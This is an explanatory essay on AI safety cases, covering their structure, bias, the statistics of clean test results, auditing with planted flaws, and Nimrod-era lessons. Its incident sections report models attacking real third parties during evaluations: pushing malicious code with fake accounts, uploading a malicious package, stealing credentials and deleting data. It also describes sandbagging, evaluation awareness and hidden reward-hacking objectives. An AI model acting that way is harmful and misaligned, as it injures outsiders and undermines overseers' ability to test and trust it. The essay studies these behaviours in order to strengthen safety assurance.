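# AI Safety Cases That Actively Seek Disconfirming Evidence

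## What is an AI safety case, and how can it become one-sided?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The company that builds the system usually writes the case before a major decision such as a release. A reviewer inside or outside the company then checks it, and a board or a regulator decides. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways for decades, and since 2024 researchers and governments have promoted them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A developer writing about its own product may gather evidence that supports the conclusion and miss evidence that would overturn it.

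*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines what counts as safe enough, arguments explain why the system meets the objective, evidence supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds. In the paper's sketch for a frontier model, risk becomes unacceptable at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The sketch applies only until better prompting and tools have improved the model by more than a year's expected progress, after which the developer has to write a new case. Even a developer that has run every recommended test has to explain convincingly why the results mean the system is safe. Until it does, the reader should assume that the system is unsafe.

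*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Until then, regulators had mostly checked compliance with rules. Now they set goals, and operators had to argue that their plants met them, on the theory that whoever builds a plant is best placed to work out how to make it safe. Offshore oil adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopted safety cases because they seemed likely to work, without conclusive evidence that they do.

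This division of labour suits a technology that changes faster than anyone can write standards for it, which is partly why Buhl and colleagues recommend it to governments. They also tell developers that spelling out why a model is safe enough is a good way to find holes in the reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Developers also face some legal pressure to document risk. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that compares its practices with California's frontier AI statute and the EU's code of practice.

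### Who publishes them

Anthropic has gone furthest towards publishing risk reports regularly. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed a single risk, sabotage by Anthropic's own models, and judged it very low but not negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in February, with a plan to publish a new one every three to six months. A post on the blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the second report, which has 186 pages. A risk report often serves as the developer's safety case, though Anthropic's covers the company's activities as a whole, while a classic safety case covers one system.

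OpenAI is at an earlier stage with safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". Still, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment, for the breadth of its evaluations and its work with outside testers.

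Safety policies, which set out how a company will assess and handle risk across all its models, are more common than safety cases. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, counts twelve companies with one, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. A developer can build a safety case on its policy, but it then has to justify the policy as well, for instance by explaining why a model below the policy's capability thresholds is safe to release.

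### The cyber example

There are a few types of argument that an AI model is safe. An *inability* argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. A *control* argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the model would behave well even if it could do otherwise. Some researchers add *deference*, which relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

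Inability is the simplest, and Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked it out in detail for cyberattacks. They use a notation named claims, arguments, evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "this model cannot do X". An argument is the reasoning that links a claim to the subclaims or evidence beneath it. Evidence is whatever establishes the lowest claims: test results, expert opinion, logs. The top of their tree looks like this:

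| Label | Element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| C1.1 | Top claim | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk |
| A1 | Argument | Every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, so it is enough to deal with both |
| C2.1 | Subclaim | The model gives attackers no uplift in conventional attacks, even without safeguards |
| C2.2 | Subclaim | The model poses no risk of novel attacks |

C2.1 is still too broad to test, so the developer breaks it into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. One of them concerns a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Nobody can test that directly either, so the developer uses proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has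 to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. If the model scores below the apprentice threshold, the result supports C1.1, higher in the tree. Each step depends on a side-claim, for example that capture-the-flag scores predict success against real infrastructure.

C2.2 works differently because a developer cannot list attacks that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues support it with monitoring for new attacks, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that this puts evidence directly under a claim with no argument in between. This is a real gap, because all three kinds of evidence concern how well the developer would respond to a novel attack, while C2.2 is the claim that the model poses no risk of one.

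The inability claim no longer holds for frontier models. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model then completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, although the networks were small and undefended and the model started with access to them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, places the Astra model at the company's "Critical" cyber level, which means that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A developer could not defend C2.1 for such a model and would have to argue from control or trustworthiness instead. The template is still a good teaching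 example because those arguments also depend on someone choosing hazards, running tests and interpreting scores.

### Bias, motive and deception

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and weigh information in favour of what one already believes. It can affect people who have no stake in the outcome. For example, an evaluator who expects a model to be bad at hacking because last year's model was may stop testing for that ability soon after the first failures.

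Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. An evaluator may have no expectation about the score but know that a high one would delay a launch, and so find objections to a high score a little more persuasive than objections to a low one. People biased by an expectation or a wish still believe what they write, whereas deliberate deception means knowing of a result that undermines the claim and hiding or misstating it.

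Deliberate and unintentional bias can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks the model performs poorly on. An evaluator could do that knowingly or without noticing, and the finished document would look the same. The two problems need different remedies, though. Bringing in an outside evaluator with no shares in the company removes the motive for bias, but the evaluator may still expect the system to be safe. Penalties for false statements do little about honest people who looked in the wrong places.

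### Where the cyber case can tilt

Developers choose which hazards to consider before they run any tests, and no later result can bear on a risk model they left out. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to test at least the "easiest" scenarios, those that take the least sophisticated capabilities, since they reason that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to be dangerous in others. This reasoning is sensible when attackers mainly lack skill, but less convincing when the concern is the number of attacks. A model that teaches a novice nothing might still let a competent gang run many more attacks, and Goemans and colleagues say that their concept of uplift needs to be extended to the scale and frequency of attacks. They do require developers to justify their choice of risk models, preferably with outside validation, and they warn that some attack methods are state secrets.

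Tests leave more room for bias. A weak effort to draw out what a model can do produces a low score, which supports an inability case. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI's figures suggest how much the set-up matters. AISI limits each task in its narrow cyber suite to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, to keep results comparable over the years, and acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. On the simulated networks it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still improve beyond that. A developer that hoped for a low score, or merely expected one, could choose the smaller budget and have a legitimate reason for it. Goemans and colleagues say that evaluators should ideally continue until no known technique would predictably bring a large improvement, but deciding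 when that point has come still requires judgement.

The results can also be interpreted one-sidedly. The newer Mythos Preview solved the harder of AISI's two networks in 3 of 10 attempts. A reader who thinks the model is weak can fairly call that unreliable and point out that nobody was defending the network, but an attacker who gets ten tries would count the same result as a success. A subtler problem arises if the team checks only surprising scores for errors. They will look for a leaked answer or a flawed task when a model does unexpectedly well, but can miss a broken tool that caused it to fail as expected. Independent review of the results, which the template includes as supporting evidence, should catch some of these problems.

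The template is weakest on reporting. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to document how they drew out the model's capabilities and to submit that record, with transcripts of individual runs, to independent review. But the tree has no claim that the case includes every relevant test the developer ran. Suppose a developer runs five task suites and the model crosses the danger threshold on one. If the team decides that this suite was badly designed and drops it, a case built on the other four can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate.

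Small overestimates compound because a case of this shape fails if any one of its components fails. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took a fragment of the cyber case with seven components and treated them as independent. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. If an author assigns 99.3% to each component when 97% would be right, confidence in the fragment should be 0.97 to the seventh power, or about 81%.

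### Is one-sidedness a fault at all?

A safety case is meant to argue for a conclusion. Competent readers don't mistake it for a neutral survey, and the author bears the burden of proof. Defenders can also say that the alternative is worse. Developers that publish test scores and then release a model are still making an inability argument (that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous). Because they don't write it down, it is hard to criticize. Goemans and colleagues make roughly this point when they say that explicit reasoning lets people see exactly where they disagree. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, which METR could hardly have done if Anthropic had not set out a case.

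Critics reply that the format shapes how its users think. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They do not think frontier AI researchers intend this, but they fear the field could drift into it by arguing for safety only once a model is finished. They also cite a harsher critic, Greenblatt, who holds that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

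The defence seems right about everything the written case includes. A reader of the cyber case can dispute its list of risk models, or doubt that capture-the-flag exercises resemble real attacks. The defence is much weaker for the fifth task suite, because the reader has no way of knowing about it. Even METR had more than the published text to work from, because Anthropic gave it non-public material for the review.

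## When does a clean test result count as evidence of safety?

A passed test is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would have failed it. A reader told only that a model passed has to guess how likely a dangerous model was to fail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the reader's conclusion about safety depends on that guess.

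### The arithmetic of a pass

Suppose that before any testing there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. The odds that it lacks the capability are then 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the model lacks the capability, and the result is a pass. If a safe model fails by accident 5% of the time (the false alarm rate), it passes 95% of the time. How often a dangerous model passes depends on the test's detection power, the probability that the test reveals a problem that exists. At a detection power of 60%, a dangerous model passes 40% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.40, or about 2.4. A pass therefore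 raises the odds of safety from 4:1 to 9.5:1, which puts the probability of danger at 1 in 10.5.

| Detection power | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.06 | 19% |
| 60% | 40% | 2.4 | 9.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 1.3% |

Passing the weakest of these tests provides almost no evidence of safety, but a safety case could truthfully report it in the same words as passing the strongest. To get the probability of danger below 1% with one test, the developer needs a detection power of just over 96%.

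On a mediocre test, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the test fails 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A failure raises the probability of danger from 20% to 75%, while a pass lowers it from 20% to about 10%.

Nobody knows the detection power of a real test exactly, and this limits how much evidence a pass can provide. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the test cannot detect the danger at all, perhaps because a tool is broken or because a dangerous model would recognise the test. Then a dangerous model passes at least 10% of the time, however good the test is otherwise. The likelihood ratio cannot exceed 9.5, and the probability of danger cannot fall below about 2.6%. Repeating the same test a thousand times would barely change that floor.

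### Repeated tests and missing failures

More tests help if they miss different things. Two tests with 60% power that miss independently bring the probability of danger down to 4.2% when the model passes both. But if the second test misses everything the first one missed, it adds nothing. Any dangerous model that got past the first test was certain to get past the second as well. (Strictly, the second pass can even be slightly bad news. If the two tests give false alarms independently, a few safe models would have failed the second test and none of the remaining dangerous ones would have, so the probability of danger creeps back up from 9.5% to 10%.)

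A long list of passed tests can amount to only one or two independent pieces of evidence, because tests can easily share blind spots. Five hacking exercises with the same small token budget will all miss an ability that takes a larger budget to show, and behavioural tests built on one simulator may all look fake in the same way.

Leaving out failures is even more misleading. The developer in the earlier example dropped the one failed task suite out of five. If the suites are independent and each has 60% power, a reader who assumes the four passes are the only results puts the probability of danger at 0.8%. A reader who also knows about the failure puts it at 8.6%, about eleven times as high.

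The reader could guard against this by assuming that the developer reports only passes, but then the passes lose nearly all their value. If the reader knows only that the model passed at least one of five suites, the likelihood ratio is 1.08, because a safe model will almost always do that and a dangerous one will do it 92% of the time. The probability of danger falls only from 20% to 18.7%. With ten suites the ratio is about 1.01. It gets closer to 1 as the number of possible unreported tests grows, and at 1 the report carries no information. This also hurts developers who report honestly. Passing five out of five suites would lower the probability of danger to 0.3%, but only if the reader knows that no other suites were run.

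### Rival explanations of a pass

A clean result can mean that the model is safe. It can also come from weak elicitation, the failure to draw out what a model can do. The model may have recognised the test and acted accordingly, which they call evaluation awareness. Or the developer may have trained the model on similar tests, so that it learned to pass them without becoming safer anywhere else. All four explanations predict a pass, so the pass alone cannot distinguish between them. (Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique from the intelligence agencies, rests on the same observation.)

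Evaluation awareness matters most for tests of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend. These tests have to establish what a model will do when it has a chance to misbehave, which AISI calls "a significantly harder scientific problem" than establishing what it can do. If a model behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested, it would pass every alignment test it recognised, and those tests would have almost no power to detect its misalignment.

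AISI tests for sabotage by having a model act as an assistant on AI safety research and giving it opportunities to undermine that research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no sabotage, though two of the models could tell the tests from real deployment data when prompted. Tests of two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, found no spontaneous sabotage either. AISI called this encouraging but not sufficient, since the models might have behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated, and it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

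### AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 attack

The rival explanations became a practical dispute in October 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations that July, during a routine cyber evaluation with open internet access. XenoSpectrum's article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) counts ten such runs out of 122, across seven models. Nine of the ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the software project of someone unconnected to the exercise, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

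*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes two fully simulated experiments run at AISI to find out whether other models would do the same.

One experiment restarted the attack partway through. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let each model continue from there, 225 times in all. With all 16 statements included, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. It continued in 3 of 25 runs even when the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Among newer Claude models, Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often did, even in conditions where they said, when asked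 directly, that continuing would harm a real person.

The other experiment started at an earlier point in the scenario. The researchers generated 100 hacking challenges, told the model which target was in scope, and gave it a summary of failed attempts to start from. They counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The last column gives the main reason in the model's reasoning when it did not try.

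| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
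| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

On these numbers, Anthropic appears to have largely fixed the problem in the Claude models it released after Mythos 5. But Järviniemi and colleagues report that those models raised the possibility of being in an alignment evaluation much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. They conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. After reading transcripts of the mid-attack replays by hand, they thought that test awareness might explain part of Opus 5.5's clean record, because models that suspect an alignment test generally don't attack.

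Anthropic puts more weight on training. XenoSpectrum reports that the company's October analysis suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. Anthropic had published some evidence for this a month earlier. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines separate break-ins by its models and describes "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing. Anthropic measured this with an evaluation held out of training and found the lowest rates in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the rate, though Anthropic found no single root cause.

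The training experiment is Anthropic's strongest evidence. Anthropic changed the training and saw the behaviour change, whereas AISI could only compare finished models that differ in many ways. Some of the improvement is probably real. But a model can still recognise an evaluation that was held out of training, so the experiment doesn't resolve AISI's objection. AISI also claims less, which makes its position easier to defend.

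In its own replication, a simulated hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 roughly 30% of the time. AISI's 100 challenges gave rates of 1% and 0.3% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, respectively. The scenarios and definitions of harm differ, so these results don't contradict each other. But a developer could cite either pair of figures in a safety case, and a reader who saw only AISI's would get a very different impression of these models.

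Some of the low scores in AISI's table have more ordinary explanations. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it may have scored zero only because the attack was too hard for it. In 153 of its 200 runs, Opus 4.8 filled its context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) before the run was due to end. Järviniemi and colleagues think its attack rate could have been higher in longer tests. This is weak elicitation, though unintentional.

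A clean result can also be luck if the behaviour is rare. If a model attacks in one run out of a hundred, 300 independent runs have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it attacks in one run out of a thousand, the chance drops to 26%. Opus 5.5's zero out of 300 is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks but poor evidence against rare ones. The actual chances of catching an attack are somewhat lower, because the runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios and so were not fully independent.

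Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks it is attacking a fake website may reason that nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its 32% figure could overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 made similar statements while attacking a real person.

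These awareness figures all come from what models write, which is an unreliable guide to what they can recognise, so a low rate of stated suspicion does not show that a model was unaware of the test. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which describes its pre-release tests, says that the model's awareness of evaluation is significant and not always put into words.

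Training on similar tests is harder to assess from published material, but it will matter more in future. Anthropic has added a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, expanded its alignment training, and published the full transcript of one Mythos 5 incident so that others can study it. These steps are sensible, but they make future models more likely to have seen something close to this scenario, so a pass on it will be weaker evidence of safety. Better evidence would come from unfamiliar tests realistic enough to rarely raise suspicion, or from records of real use.

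### Measuring detection power with planted problems

A chemist can check whether a test for lead works by trying it on water known to contain lead. This is a positive control, which uses a known problem, either planted or reused, to show whether the test can find it. AI researchers can do something similar by deliberately training a flaw into a model and asking auditors who don't know what the flaw is to look for it.

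*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers taught a language model about systematic errors in reward models, the AI systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these errors, which gave it a hidden objective of pleasing the reward model, and checked that it also exploited errors it had only read about. Four teams then investigated the language model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams found the objective, and the fourth, the only one without access to the model's parameters and training data, did not.

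Three successes out of four would be a detection power of 75%. In the worked example, a clean audit would lower the probability of danger from 20% to 6%. But with only four teams, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, which would leave the probability of danger anywhere between about 17% and 0.2%. Pooling the teams is also questionable, because the one that failed had much less to work with. An outside auditor who can only query a model is more like that team than the other three.

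AI auditors did worse on the same model. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that investigates a model on its own. It found the root cause in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many separate investigations. With the same 5% false alarm rate as before, a clean report would leave the probability of danger at 18.6% in the first setup and 13% in the second. Current agents are probably better, but someone has to measure the improvement before a safety case can rely on them.

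A single planted flaw shows only how well auditors find that flaw. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret political loyalty, which the models do not admit to when asked. The researchers gave an auditing agent different sets of tools and compared its success. Some tools that worked well on their own helped the agent little when it had to decide how to use them, and success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained in the behaviour. Detection power therefore depends on the combination of auditor, tools, access and type of flaw. A developer that quotes one figure for its audit's detection power has to explain why the planted flaws resemble the ones it is worried about.

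It is hard to explain why success at finding planted flaws should carry over to real audits. Researchers choose flaws they know how to plant, and a flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find. People playing an auditing game also expect to find something and keep looking, whereas auditors of a new product may be content with a clean report. And an experiment in which every model has a flaw can't measure the false alarm rate, because that requires testing some clean models too.

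### Anthropic's four incidents and two scans

Real incidents can also serve as controls. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, not counting the one at AISI, in which its models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One outside company had built all the exercises.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.
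- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.
- An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task.

Mythos 5 had been through Anthropic's pre-release audit. The system card rated its behaviour about as good as Opus 4.8's and better than that of nearly every earlier Claude model. It reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, but Anthropic says the audit gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic also says it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within scope. One miss isn't enough to estimate a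 detection rate, but it shows that an audit can give a fairly reassuring result even when the problem it was looking for is present.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it has studied in depth. The cyberattack filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters on autonomous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. New monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards caught all but the Mythos 5 incident. These were easy tests, because a monitor built after an incident should catch that incident, so the miss is more informative than the successes.

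The search for the incidents was itself a test that gave a misleadingly clean result. Anthropic first used an AI agent to quickly scan about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet during a cyber evaluation, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. But the scan had missed a set of transcripts from other exercises with internet access. Anthropic found these in August, while assembling material for METR's independent investigation, and the Opus 4.6 incident was among them. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) dates that incident to January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

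The agent read 141,000 transcripts, but it could not detect anything in the ones missing from its search. A better reader would not have helped, because the error was in choosing which transcripts to read. Anthropic found the gap because an outside reviewer needed the files, not by checking its own scan. Anthropic's risk reports argue partly from the absence of observed misalignment, so the coverage of searches like this one matters well beyond the four incidents.

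Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A filter for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

The wider scan is much better evidence than the July result. It covered over 3,000 times as many transcripts, and it passed a positive control by recovering the four incidents. But the control was small, and recovering four out of four is statistically compatible with a detection power as low as 47%. All four incidents also came from exercises by one company, and Anthropic already knew about them when it began the scan.

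## What happened with safety cases in aviation, defence and other industries?

The best-documented failure of a safety case concerns the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to the *Nimrod Review*, fuel escaped during air-to-air refuelling and ignited when it touched an exposed part of a duct. The Nimrod's safety case, completed eighteen months before the fire, should have identified the danger.

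The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out what had gone wrong. Haddon-Cave (2009) reports in *The Nimrod Review* that BAE Systems drew up the safety case with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod, and that QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

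Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He concluded that people working with proper skill and care would have found and dealt with the fire risks, and so prevented the loss of XV230.

He traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An engineer who believes this has little reason to look for new ways the aircraft could catch fire. They only have to write down why each known hazard is under control, and a thin explanation is enough because everyone already accepts the conclusion. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the outcome as a documentary exercise rather than an analytical one.

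Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of the aircraft's safety than it seemed. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 each played a crucial part in the loss. The full combination had therefore existed for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began, and about 17 when the aircraft was lost. Suppose, very roughly, that such a combination causes one loss every 17 years on average. The chance of 12 years without a loss is then 49%, compared with nearly 100% if the combination is harmless, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "harmless" is only about 2. Someone who initially put the probability of a fatal flaw at 20% should still have put it at 11% after seeing the record.

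There had also been several earlier incidents, which Risktec says should have served as a "wake up call". Involving three organisations probably helped less than it seemed to, because people who share an assumption tend to overlook the same things.

In a speech to the Nuclear Industry Association, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the failings of the military safety case regime, including excessive length, obscure language, too little input from operators and "prior assumptions of safety". His review had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They mention this because the International AI Safety Report cites a proposal to review risk cases alongside safety cases. Haddon-Cave had intended risk cases to replace safety cases. Renaming alone would probably have changed little, since a team that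 assumes its system is safe can write a complacent risk case too.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself encourages failures like this. She sets out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) and other papers, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) condenses them into three. The main one is that starting by presuming a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. The second is that teams often write the case after finishing the system, when the design is hard to change and the pressure to show that the system is safe is greatest. The third is that teams treat the case as paperwork. All three fit the Nimrod, whose MR2 version entered service in 1979, 22 years before work on its safety case began.

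Feakins and colleagues see the second problem in frontier AI too. They point out that aircraft makers base their safety arguments on engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step.

Leveson also worries that a safety case leads regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should be acting as adversaries. Andrew Rae summarised the concern this way in *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a system safety mailing list.

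Her alternative is to start from the ways a system could be unsafe. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method she developed, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls each part of the system. For every command, they ask when giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would be dangerous. With an insulin pump, they would ask what could make it deliver a dose to a patient whose blood sugar is already low. STPA gives people a reason to keep looking for hazards, but it doesn't determine when a system is safe enough. Someone still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and defend that judgement with something like a safety case.

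Some safety engineers doubt that safety cases are especially prone to bias. Peter Ladkin, replying to Rae, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs in the US don't "suffer from it in spades". Many of these engineers work for the manufacturer and approve designs on the regulator's behalf. In another thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one contributor mentioned companies that present the same case for the same equipment in civil aviation and in safety-case regimes, and had seen no sign of systematic bias. According to another message in the thread, safety-case regimes may wrongly approve systems more often than regimes that prescribe specific measures, but this shouldn't be called confirmation bias.

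These are the impressions of experienced people, not measurements. If companies present the same case to both regulators, both could also miss the same problems. Ladkin's question has become less persuasive since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call the crashes an egregious example of engineers not dealing with a hazard, in this case a fault in a single sensor. But the 737 MAX went through civil certification, not a safety-case regime, so the crashes also support his point that the problem is not unique to safety cases.

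Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all the failures in modern aircraft to the step in which engineers check that the safety requirements cover every hazard. They report no accident that came from a failure in the later step, checking the system against those requirements. If AI is similar, bias in the cyber case is most dangerous in the choice of risk models, before anyone runs a test.

Researchers at the University of York, which produced some of the founding work on safety cases, accept more of Leveson's argument. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call confirmation bias a credible risk, though they reject the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this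 bias.

Hawkins wants to keep the safety case but change how people write it. His worked example is an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, which the author must assess rather than assume. The author then adds one level of argument, with separate claims about the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before going deeper, the author must look for possible challenges to this level, decide how to address them, and do so. The author repeats this process until every claim rests on evidence. Independent reviewers examine the case, possibly several times while it is being written, and someone must keep it up to date as the system or its use changes.

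This answers the complaint about timing well, because a challenge raised early can still change the pump. It is a weaker answer to confirmation bias, since the people who propose a claim may also write the challenges, and a team convinced that the Nimrod was safe anyway could have written easy ones. The first level of the pump argument also covers only the hazards in the project's hazard log, so a hazard that nobody logged gets no claim unless someone challenges the log itself. The pump is an illustration, so it can't show whether authors who use the method find more hazards than authors who don't.

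Hawkins sees no need for new notations, since the existing ones build on a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in the 1950s. Toulmin's model includes rebuttals, circumstances in which a claim would not hold. But the key Hawkins gives for the most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation, has symbols for claims, strategies, context and evidence, and none for rebuttals. An author can draw a complete diagram with these symbols without recording any reason for doubt. Other researchers have proposed ways to include opposing arguments, such as eliminative argumentation, which builds the case around doubts.

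### Do safety cases improve decisions?

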